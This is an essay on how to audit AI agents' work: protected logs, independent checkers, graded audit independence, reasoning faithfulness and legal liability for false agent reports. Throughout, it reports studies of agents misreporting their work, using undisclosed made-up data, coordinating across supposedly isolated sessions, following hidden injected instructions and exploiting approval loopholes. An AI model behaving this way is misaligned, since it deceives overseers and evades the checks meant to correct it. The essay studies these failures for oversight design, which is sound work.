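Forbidding replies could let faults in the testing go unnoticed, as Sion and April's experiment shows. Their software had a fault that made many of the checkers' tests fail on every program, including correct ones. An agent's reply revealed the fault. After receiving a list of supposed failures, the agent correctly answered that the software had run the tests without the inputs they needed, and it left its program unchanged. If the researchers had used the checker's raw results to decide which programs to release, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Once they ran the tests properly, the number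 fell to eight.

Anybody could verify the agent's answer by running the tests again, whereas the reply about small businesses only described known facts more favourably. The essay suggests roughly this rule: an auditor who objects that a claim lacks support should accept it only after receiving that support or explaining why it is no longer necessary. Krishnan worries that this is too strict, because a good argument can legitimately change how somebody reads the same facts. But the rule seems reasonable for an agent's claims about its own work, since most of them concern whether something happened, which evidence can settle.

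### Coordination between copies

Copies of a model may give the same answer without any contact, whereas a cashier may need a bookkeeper's help with a theft. The number of copies that approve a piece of work is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to get bad work approved. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model's leniency towards its own work can look like collusion even when no model intends to protect another.

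Models that can exchange messages may also coordinate openly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security test had communicated and acted together in July. A developer who relies on separate sessions therefore needs to check that they are isolated, for example that the agents cannot write to the same files or reach the same website.

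## Who keeps the record of what an agent did?

An employer who doesn't want a storekeeper to keep his own stock list has to pay someone else to keep it, because stock movements go unrecorded unless a person writes them down. An AI agent, however, can act only through tools that its scaffold runs, so the scaffold can log every request and result automatically.

Two duties are incompatible if someone who holds both could do something wrong and then hide it. An agent that can't alter the log of its actions can't do this, so the company gets the separation it needs without hiring anyone. The same separation let researchers catch agents claiming to have read files they had never opened.

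The problem returns if the agent can write to its own log, if several agents share one account, if the agent can act in ways the log doesn't capture, or if nobody reads the log.

### Who can change the log

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Operating systems protect their logs better, for example by marking a file as append-only, so that programs can add lines but not change or delete existing ones. The same protection is fairly easy to add to agents.

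This keeps the agent away from the log, but the company that deploys the agent may still be able to edit it. That matters when the company offers the log as evidence to a customer or regulator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves the protection of logs to the deployer, whom an outsider may have reason to doubt.

A common defence against tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, which changes if the data change. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 40, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in entry 41. But a person who controls the whole log can edit entry 40 and then recompute every later fingerprint. They can also delete the last 20 of 100 entries, because a chain that stops at entry 80 is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted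 genetic design, acknowledges that its system's log has both weaknesses. The remedy is to regularly give an outsider the latest fingerprint and the number of entries, so that the outsider can later check the log against them.

None of this reveals events the scaffold never recorded. *Hearsay* (2026) therefore treats the scaffold itself as untrusted. The scaffold has to call the model to get anything done, so an outside ledger can record each request on its way to the model and each reply on its way back. A program then compares the ledger with the scaffold's record. The scaffold omitted anything that appears only in the ledger, and invented or altered anything that appears only in its own record.

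The comparison needs to be mechanical, because readers who were only given the ledger answered questions no better than before. They mostly cited the agent's own words from it, and a ledger can prove that the agent wrote "all tests pass" without proving that the tests passed.

### Shared accounts and unlogged effects

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared service accounts (logins for software) can weaken the audit trail. Suppose one agent at a printing firm approves invoices and another pays them, and both log in as "finance-bot". Even if nobody has tampered with the records, they show only that finance-bot approved and paid an invoice, not whether one agent did both. Giving each agent its own account easily solves this.

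Capturing everything an agent does is harder. An agent may write and run a script in a single tool call, however many files the script deletes. The log will contain the command but perhaps none of the deletions.

An entry can also contain too little detail. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for authorising agents requires seven fields in an audit record. They include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet this requirement and show that the agent sent forty emails without showing who received them.

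Zhao would test whether a log contains every external action by comparing it in both directions with a record that the agent doesn't write, kept at a point every such action must pass through. For email, this could be the log of the company's mail gateway. But if the agent can send messages by a route that avoids the gateway, they may be missing from both logs. Restricting the agent's routes can therefore improve the record as much as better logging can.

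### What a reviewer gains from logs and code

KPMG also advises companies to ask whether anyone retains and reviews their agents' logs. A log can't expose anything if nobody reads it. In Dixon, the bank's statements could have exposed the fraud years before the city clerk asked for them.

In May 2026, the journal *Science* reported that two AI research systems had made up data and had run experiments several times but reported only the best outcome (opening reposted by Library Learning Space, 2026). The results had already appeared in a preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about them.

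In one experiment, Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory a dataset with 20% or 30% of the test labels deliberately made wrong, so a reported accuracy much above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its twenty runs. It had often used only part of the dataset or generated its own, and it sometimes didn't disclose this in the finished paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its twenty runs. When it generated a dataset, it recorded a reason in its log (faster training or prototyping) but didn't mention the switch in its paper.

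The preprint describes real experiments on undisclosed artificial data. That is misleading, and "making up data" is a fair but harsh description of it. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* goes beyond what the preprint describes by saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault. For each kind, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The reviewer saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

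| Fault | Caught: paper alone | Caught: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

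The reviewer was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code.

None of the four faults is fabricated data, so the study doesn't show how much logs and code help to detect fabrication. The closest is leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Luo and colleagues planted this fault by hand because neither system committed it. They changed the code and altered the logs to match, so the reviewer always had truthful logs. If a system could edit its own log, the reviewer might gain much less from reading it.

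The false alarms would be a problem in practice. Suppose 10 of 100 submitted papers contain a fault. At the average rates, a reviewer with logs and code would catch about 8 of them but also wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound papers. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out. That seems sensible, but journals should use a model's assessment only to choose which papers a person examines more closely.

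### Grading the independence of an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence, one of which is control of the record. The grades are roughly as follows.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do auditor and agent share? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and host | The agent |
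| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or host, but not the same version of the model | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing entries before signing them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator | No AI component, and no route for data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

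An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a single weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved clean report. If a regulator's auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's account of its work, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0.

Their main example is an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records, and raises an exception when they don't match. Each month it also writes an attestation about its own exceptions. The audit scores 0 on all three questions, because the agent is reviewing itself, with the same model, from its own account. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four things that could go wrong:

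- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress an exception. The attestation will reveal this only if the agent realises that the note misled it.
- A supplier sends the same invoice twice with different payment details. If the agent missed this while matching the documents, it may well miss it again.
- An operator later removes an exception from the log. Nothing ties the attestation to what originally happened, so nobody can detect the change.
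- The agent secretly coordinates with the agent that audits it. This can't happen here, but only because there is no second agent.

Suppose the company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the matching from the provider's logs. The grades become 1, 0 and 1, so the audit as a whole still gets 0. The hidden instruction may well mislead the second agent too, and an operator can still rewrite the logs.

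An outside firm could instead use another company's model, a simple program for the matching, and signed records from secure hardware. That audit would score 2, 3 and 3. The program would catch the duplicate invoice, and the signed records would expose any later change to the log.

### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The calculation uses values they chose, not measurements of any agent or audit team.

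They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both agents. By the shared-failure arithmetic, the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, so it reports 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed (0.6 × 9.9%). Varying the shared portion from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80% gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out any faults the human auditors might find themselves, so it is a poor estimate of what a real internal audit would achieve.

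In the model, the internal audit also has no chance of detecting altered logs or secret coordination, whatever the values of those two rates. This is nearly true by definition for altered logs, since the auditor has only the altered version, but it is more debatable for secret coordination, because an ordinary log might still contain signs of it.

The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three grades, can also mislead. In the same model, an internal team that uses a different company's model and has well-protected records detects at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, but its overall grade is 1 because it belongs to the audited company. An audit that scores 2 on every question gets a higher overall grade but detects as little as 45.8% of some kinds of fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, which is much more useful than publishing only the lowest.

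### An untampered record may cover only part of the work

Evidence can earn the top grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that fingerprinted the content at 3,413 public internet addresses. Its program stopped reading each one after 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount, so they may have held more that it never read. The company could sign a correct fingerprint of the part it read and give a copy to an outsider, but that fingerprint would not cover any content past the limit.

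Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state

- whether the observation behind it finished
- which set of events or items it was drawn from
- what it leaves out, and why

A log might, for example, come with a statement that it contains every file operation in a session but nothing done by subagents. An auditor could use it to show that the main agent never opened a certain file, but couldn't rule out that a subagent did. If a record has no such statement, Ghanem and Al-Bander would let auditors draw conclusions only about the events in it.

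From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the article doesn't require that tampering be detectable. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### What it costs to split an agent's permissions

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured what happens when several components divide the power to act on a computer:

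1. A planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file.
2. A policy gate, which follows fixed rules and uses no AI model, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor runs the action only if it has a valid approval.
4. An auditor reviews the ledger of all these steps. The agent can't write to the gate's rules or to the ledger.

An early version let an agent get a harmless file approved and then change its contents before the executor ran it, like altering a cheque after someone has signed it. In two of seven such tests, the altered file deleted a decoy. Jing closed this loophole by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file. A later version still let an agent reuse an old approval, so Jing also made each approval valid only once.

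Jing then tested the system with 54 ordinary tasks and 117 disguised attempts to do something forbidden. The last version also ran in a sandbox, which limits the files a program can change.

| Set-up | Forbidden attempts that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Divided roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Divided roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The 11.1% is six tasks out of 54, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing at first counted eleven refusals, or 20.4%, but five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed.

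The sandbox caused all six remaining refusals. The gate permitted changes in some places where the sandbox did not, so the refusals came mostly from mismatched lists of permissions. Dividing the roles did not by itself block any ordinary work, and a developer could probably avoid many of the refusals by aligning the lists.

However, these figures leave out the time that people would spend answering approval requests and the time that the agent would spend waiting, which together may be the largest burden. Jing simply counted an action as approved whenever the gate asked a person for approval, which is a cautious way to count attacks.

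The ledger had its own problems. Even without tampering, it lost 9.66% of entries when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses in Jing's tests, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Looking up a recent approval also became slower as the ledger grew, taking 164 milliseconds at 50,000 lines. Jing cut this to less than one millisecond by starting the search from the newest entry.

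Jing worked alone on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 succeeded, or 7.6%. The rates are close, but the simulation had predicted success for five different attacks among the 66, all of which failed.

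## What can only the agent itself report?

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why an agent interpreted a request as it did, or which of its own results it distrusted. A company that kept the log and threw away the agent's report would lose this information. Auditors and drug regulators have the same problem with people. They require an account from the person who did the work, but don't treat it as sufficient.

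### What managers must put in writing

Near the end of an audit, the company's managers, normally the chief executive and the finance director, sign a letter to the auditor. The PCAOB's standard on these letters, *AS 2805*, lists what they should cover. For example, managers state that they have handed over all the financial records and that there are no undisclosed side agreements, and they report what they know of any fraud.

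Auditors can test some of these statements against other evidence. For instance, they look for deals between the company and people connected to it, and ask for a written statement about them even if the search finds nothing wrong. Other statements concern things only the managers know. If a company plans to close one of its businesses, the auditor may find little evidence of the plan beyond what managers say, so the letter serves as evidence of their intentions.

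If managers refuse to sign their statements, the auditor can't give a clean opinion, and will ordinarily decline to give any opinion or resign. Even if the managers sign, an auditor who could not carry out a necessary test on something important must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. If other evidence contradicts one of the managers' statements, the auditor has to investigate and reconsider how far to trust the rest.

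### The investigator's opinion

Clinical trials treat the investigator's opinion in a similar way. If a patient in a drug trial develops liver damage, the American rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the investigator to report it to the sponsor immediately and assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The investigator has usually met the patient and may know about a drinking habit that the trial's forms don't cover.

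FDA's draft guidance *Investigator Responsibilities* (2021) says the sponsor must also reach its own judgment. Certain kinds of liver damage are so rare, and so strongly linked to drugs, that a single case can be revealing. An investigator can learn very little from one heart attack in an elderly patient, but the sponsor can compare heart attacks across the whole drug and placebo groups and may find more in the drug group.

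Under *Annex III Safety Reporting* of the European Union's clinical trial regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's opinion that the drug caused the harm. A sponsor who disagrees has to send the regulator both opinions. This would be a good rule for agents too. A checker who thinks an agent's doubt is unfounded should keep the doubt in the report and add the disagreement.

Nilsson and Basile argue in *Investigator assessment of causality* that investigators' opinions on non-serious events have little value, although most trials still collect them. They cite the explanation in an FDA template for reviewers that such opinions tend to reflect what people already know about the drug. An agent that had to justify every edit would probably also produce a lot of text with no new information, so it makes sense to ask for reasons only where the agent had a real choice.

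### What a log leaves out

Suppose the owner of a printing firm asks an agent to remove duplicate payments from the year's ledger. The log will show which entries the agent read and which it deleted, but it may not show

- how the agent understood the request. "Duplicate payments" could mean that the bookkeeper entered one payment twice, or that the firm paid one invoice twice. In the second case the supplier owes the firm a refund, and deleting the entry hides this.
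- what the agent considered and dropped. It might have thought of comparing the ledger with suppliers' statements and decided not to bother. An idea that the agent never tried leaves no tool call.
- where the agent was unsure. Two payments of €900 to one supplier on the same day may be a duplicate or two instalments. The deletion looks the same in the log whether the agent had good evidence or guessed.

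Some logs also keep the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but many don't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found such text in only 11.5% of the programming sessions they studied. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored a summary. The agents' final reports didn't make up for the missing reasoning very well, since only about 5% of their claims concerned something the agent had not done.

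### When the log alone misleads

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) shows what can go wrong when a judge looks only at an agent's actions. It tested 13 models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where some calculations are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a capability index measures how comfortably a factory's output stays within its specifications. The index means little if the process is unstable, so an agent that finds instability should stop or take a different approach.

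An automatic scorer read a trace of each agent's analyses. Agents correctly continued in 92% of cases where a check had succeeded, but correctly stopped or changed course in only 19% of cases where one had failed. The scorer was designed to count any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent's report didn't use the result.

Three certified quality-control experts then read the reports for a sample of these decisions. The sample included 32 cases where a check had failed and the scorer had marked the agent wrong. In 17 of them, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action in its report. In the other 15, it withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to represent all decisions of this kind, Peng and colleagues estimate that agents were right 17% of the time according to the scorer and 50% according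 to the experts.

One agent calculated a capability index of 1.545 even though the measuring equipment had failed its check. In its report, the agent gave the number, disclosed the failed check, and explicitly declined to conclude that the process was acceptable. The trace contains the forbidden calculation, but only the report shows that the agent didn't rely on it. Another agent warned against trusting an index when it first reported it, but presented the same number as a finding in the summary. A judge who saw only the calculations couldn't distinguish the two agents.

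The scorer could also be too lenient. The experts read 20 reports on decisions where the check had succeeded and found that six claimed too much, even though the agent had taken the correct route.

Peng and colleagues treat the trace score as a measure of what agents calculated, so the scorer isn't faulty. It would be a mistake, though, to use the score to judge whether the agents' conclusions were sound. The experts' verdicts don't clear the agents either, since an estimated 47% of reports still acted on invalid evidence when a check had failed. That estimate comes from only 40 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 61%.

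Replacing the experts with models didn't work well. Three models answered the same questions about the same reports. GPT-6 Astra flagged every report that used invalid evidence after a failed check, but it also flagged half of the reports that didn't, including nearly all of those in which an invalid index was calculated but withheld. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 39% of the reports that used invalid evidence. All three models agreed on 34 of 60 decisions and matched the experts on 88% of those, so they could at least reduce the number of reports that people have to read.

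The trace also doesn't show whether an agent ignored a failed check or chose its calculation before seeing the result. In 174 of the errors, the agent had correctly recorded a failed check before the calculation that the check ruled out. But the agents wrote these traces themselves, and a single script can run both the check and the calculation, so the order in the trace may not be the order in which the agent learned the result and made its choice. Someone could ask the agent, but making it run the check in a separate step would be more reliable, because the software's own log would then show that the agent received the result before the calculation ran.

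### Do models report their reasons accurately?

An agent may be the only source for its reasons and still describe them wrongly. Most of the evidence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers A.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that the answer is B, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
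3. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. The same paper reports much higher figures from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 open-weight models and found their reasoning faithful in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

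Some of this disagreement may come from how studies measure faithfulness. A classifier has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the choice of classifier affects the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers know the true reasons only in specially constructed tasks, and that training that improves one measure of faithfulness may not improve another.

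People have the same weakness. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Models can leave out a reason or make it sound better than it is. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source document when their safety training pulls them away from it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned departing from it. The paper considers Claude's pattern more dangerous, because the reasoning looks responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction. But a reader who has the instruction can spot the departure in Claude's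 reasoning, whereas GPT-4o's gives no sign of it. This is a good reason to show the instruction to whoever reads an agent's explanation. The models tested are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The hint experiments may understate how much a model's chain of thought reveals on long tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but an agent that compares hundreds of invoices probably has to write down much of what it finds to use it later. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR argued in 2025 that chain of thought may be highly informative even when it isn't fully faithful. But an agent writes its report after the work, so the report could describe the agent's reasons less accurately than text written along the way.

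The evidence supports using an agent's stated reasons as leads. If the agent says it was unsure about an entry, someone should look at that entry. If it mentions no doubts, the reader shouldn't conclude that there were none.

### Lost memory and repeated runs

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the scaffold may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. The agent may then have to explain a choice it made in the part it can no longer read. It can still produce a plausible explanation, but it will be a guess based on what remains.

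Auditors face a milder version of this problem when a company replaces its managers. The PCAOB still requires the current managers to sign for the whole period, including the months before they arrived. A new finance director can ask colleagues who were there, but the agent may have nobody to ask. It would help if the agent wrote down its reasons and doubts in a file as it made each important choice. These notes could be as inaccurate as any other chain of thought, but the agent would write them while it could still read the material it was deciding about.

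A company can also rerun an agent on the same task from the same starting point, which it can't do with a person. Suppose the printing firm runs the agent ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the ledger. If seven runs delete one of the two €900 payments and three keep both, the case is doubtful, whatever the agent originally reported. The firm could also give the two payments different invoice numbers and run the agent again. If the agent now keeps both, the invoice numbers probably influence its decision, and the firm can learn this without relying on the agent's own explanation.

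Repeated runs show what an agent tends to do, which may differ from what it did the first time. In *DMAIC-Bench*, each model tried every task three times. Depending on the model, at least one attempt took the correct route in 23% to 37% of tasks, but all three did in only 10% to 29%. Runs can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all misread "duplicate payments" in the same way.

The firm can also put the same question to several copies of the finished session, none of which will know what the others answered. A manager questioned repeatedly would remember the first answer and try to stay consistent with it. Asking is often worthwhile. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agents gave far better information about their work when asked directly than they did in their reports. But the record contained the answers to those questions, and it may not contain the answer to a question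 about the agent's motives.

### Who should write each sentence

Suppose the agent has finished with the ledger and sends the owner a six-sentence report. The owner would do better to get that information from several sources.

| Sentence | Who should supply it |
|---|---|
| "I deleted 37 entries worth €48,210." | A program that compares the ledger before and after |
| "The payments in the ledger now match the bank statement." | A program or colleague who repeats the comparison, using a statement straight from the bank |
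| "I took 'duplicate' to mean entered twice, and deleted an entry if another had the same supplier, amount and invoice number." | The agent |
| "I left six pairs alone because they have no invoice numbers and may be instalments." | The agent |
| "No duplicates remain." | A separate checker, who starts from the request and the original ledger |
| "The ledger is ready for the annual accounts." | The owner |

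The first two sentences need no inside knowledge. The PCAOB calls checking the arithmetic "recalculation" and independently repeating a procedure "reperformance". Here, reperformance would reveal a mistake. The original ledger showed payments of €1,244,210, and the bank statement shows €1,200,000. After the agent's deletions, the ledger shows €1,196,000, €4,000 too little. The firm had actually paid one €4,000 invoice twice, and the agent deleted the record of the second payment.

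The bank statement proves that something is wrong, and the agent's third sentence helps explain it. The agent said that it took "duplicate" to mean entered twice, so the owner can guess that it didn't consider invoices paid twice, and can search the 37 deletions for one that the bank paid. The supplier owes the firm €4,000.

The third sentence also contains a testable rule. A program can apply the rule to the original ledger and list the entries it would delete. If the list contains only 36 of the 37, the agent broke its own rule at least once. The owner should then find out what happened and examine the agent's other claims more closely, as an auditor does when a statement is contradicted.

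Nobody can verify that the agent was unsure about the six pairs, but this hardly matters because the owner can call the suppliers and ask. Checking six pairs takes far less time than checking the whole ledger, and without the agent's report the owner wouldn't know which six to check.

The agent is a poor judge of whether any duplicate payments remain, since it may miss the same ones twice, for example when the ledger spells a supplier's name two ways. A separate checker could search for equal amounts paid within a few days of each other, whatever the supplier's name. The agent can still help by listing what it didn't search.

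The agent may recommend accepting the ledger without knowing what the owner needs it for. Six unresolved pairs might not matter for a rough look at the year's spending, but the owner would want to settle them before filing a tax return.

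## Who answers for a false report about an agent's work?

If an audit firm approves accounts it never properly checked, investors can sue it and a regulator can stop it from practising. Dividing work among several people would deter much less fraud if those caught by a check faced no consequences. It would still help colleagues correct each other's honest mistakes.

### Sanctions for people

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and finance director must sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read it and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that these bring important information to their attention. Without that requirement,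 an executive could truthfully certify a false report by avoiding finding out what was wrong with it.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if they do so wilfully. An executive who certifies false accounts but sincerely believes them commits no crime under this section.

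Regulators can fine auditors and bar them from audit work. In 2024 the SEC found that the American firm BF Borgers had copied old working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as records of new audits, much as an agent might claim to have read files it never opened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from auditing the companies it regulates. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

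The FDA can disqualify a clinical investigator who repeatedly or deliberately submits false information. The investigator gets a chance to explain and can ask for a hearing. A disqualified investigator may no longer receive experimental drugs or run trials that support an application to the FDA. The agency also re-examines data the investigator has already submitted, and can withdraw a drug's approval if the remaining data don't support it. These measures protect patients even if the threat of disqualification doesn't deter false reporting.

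### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in 1968. A penalty deters a person who weighs costs and benefits if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the wrong

Suppose a manager can earn a €50,000 bonus by overstating sales, and would keep it even if caught. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed €500,000 to deter him. If he owns only €200,000, no fine can do that, which is one argument for prison sentences and professional bans. If having a colleague record the sales raises the chance of detection to 50%, any penalty above €100,000 is enough.

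Separation and sanctions can therefore partly replace each other. But deterrence still requires some chance of being caught and, for anyone who is caught, losing the gain or being penalized.

### Why the agent can't pay

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics and law of delegation to AI. It divides the usual sanctions into ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. An AI agent has no assets, licence or career to lose. A company can stop using it, but other customers will keep running the same model.

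Developers could try to give agents something to lose. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent which cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. It might hide a mistake to avoid a fine. Kolt adds that sanctions address motivation, but agents often cause harm through incompetence.

After a false report, a developer can retrain the model with a different reward, which may make such reports rarer but doesn't compensate anyone the first report harmed. Suppose a security firm has an agent review a client's payments software. The agent skips 46 files but claims to have read everything, as one did in OverclaimBench, and the firm passes the report on. A thief later steals €200,000 from the client through a flaw in one of the skipped files, and retraining the model won't recover that money.

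### Who could have prevented the loss?

That leaves the employee who accepted the report, the security firm that deployed the agent, and the model's developer.

| Who might pay | What they could have done | Why they may be the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | compared the report with the execution log | may lack the time, the access or €200,000 |
| The security firm | paid for checks, or limited what the agent does | can't retrain the model |
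| The developer | tested and retrained the model for all its customers | may not know who relies on a report, or for what |

Kolt warns against naively applying agency law, the rules about people who act for others, to decide who is liable. Under those rules, a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control they had, so the security firm could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He also borrows the rule that makes people liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. He doubts that liability for AI agents should be limited to foreseeable harm, as it usually is, because their behaviour is so hard to predict.

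Other writers give more direct grounds for holding the security firm responsible. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company answers for a human agent who signs contracts in its name. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the leading American summary of agency law treats a program as its user's instrument, which would mean a firm can't blame the software for acting on its own. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* looks at what a business led its customers to believe a chatbot could do, whatever the business had authorised. A client who receives a review under the security firm's name has a strong argument of this kind.

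Holding the firm liable first seems right, because it chose the agent and sold the result. The firm could also have used a program to compare the log with the list of files and find, in seconds, the 46 that the agent never opened. But the firm should be able to recover part of the loss from the developer if the developer knew that its model often makes false claims like this and didn't warn customers.

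Liability also affects whether the firm checks reports at all. Suppose one report in twenty is false and each false report costs a client €1,000. Suppose also that checking a report costs €20 and that checks catch 60% of the false ones.

- If the firm pays for all the harm, it expects to lose €50 per report without the check. With the check it expects to lose €40, made up of €20 for the check and €20 for the false reports it misses. So it checks.
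- If only a third of clients discover the harm and claim, it expects to lose about €17 without the check and €27 with it. So it doesn't.

In the second case the check still prevents €30 of harm and costs €20. A court could restore the incentive by awarding more than the client lost, but giving clients the log, so that more of them discover false reports, may be easier.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

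In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Two years later, a court in Hamm, Germany, rejected a similar defence. A chatbot on a cosmetic surgery website had said that the two doctors who ran the business were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. Eckert explains in *Liability for AI* (2026) that the court treated the chatbot as part of the business, and would have held the business responsible even if all the chatbot's training data had been accurate. The judgment was not yet final when Eckert wrote.

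The two cases do not show courts effectively imposing strict liability, or liability without fault, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests they may. The Canadian tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages because Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The German court ordered the business to stop making the claims, which is a much milder remedy than damages.

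The reasoning in LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich regional court, is more relevant to agents' reports. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had associated two publishers with fraud and subscription traps, though none of the linked web pages did so. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they selected and combined material in new words, and that Google could have compared them with their sources. The publishers couldn't have sued the people who wrote the web pages, who had never made these claims. The court reasoned that the publishers would have had too little protection if Google didn't answer for the summaries either.

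Google objected that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement isn't harmless just because a reader could disprove it with further research. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The same is true of an agent's report, which people read mainly to avoid reading the log.

German courts disagree on this. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in September 2026, in a case where Google's AI had attributed another man's criminal proceedings to a local doctor. A Berlin court had treated AI Overviews as a form of search result in June, but the summary in that case had repeated its sources accurately. Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule.

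A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore removes the reward for poor supervision that Kolt worried about, but it doesn't specify how the developer and the security firm should divide the €200,000.

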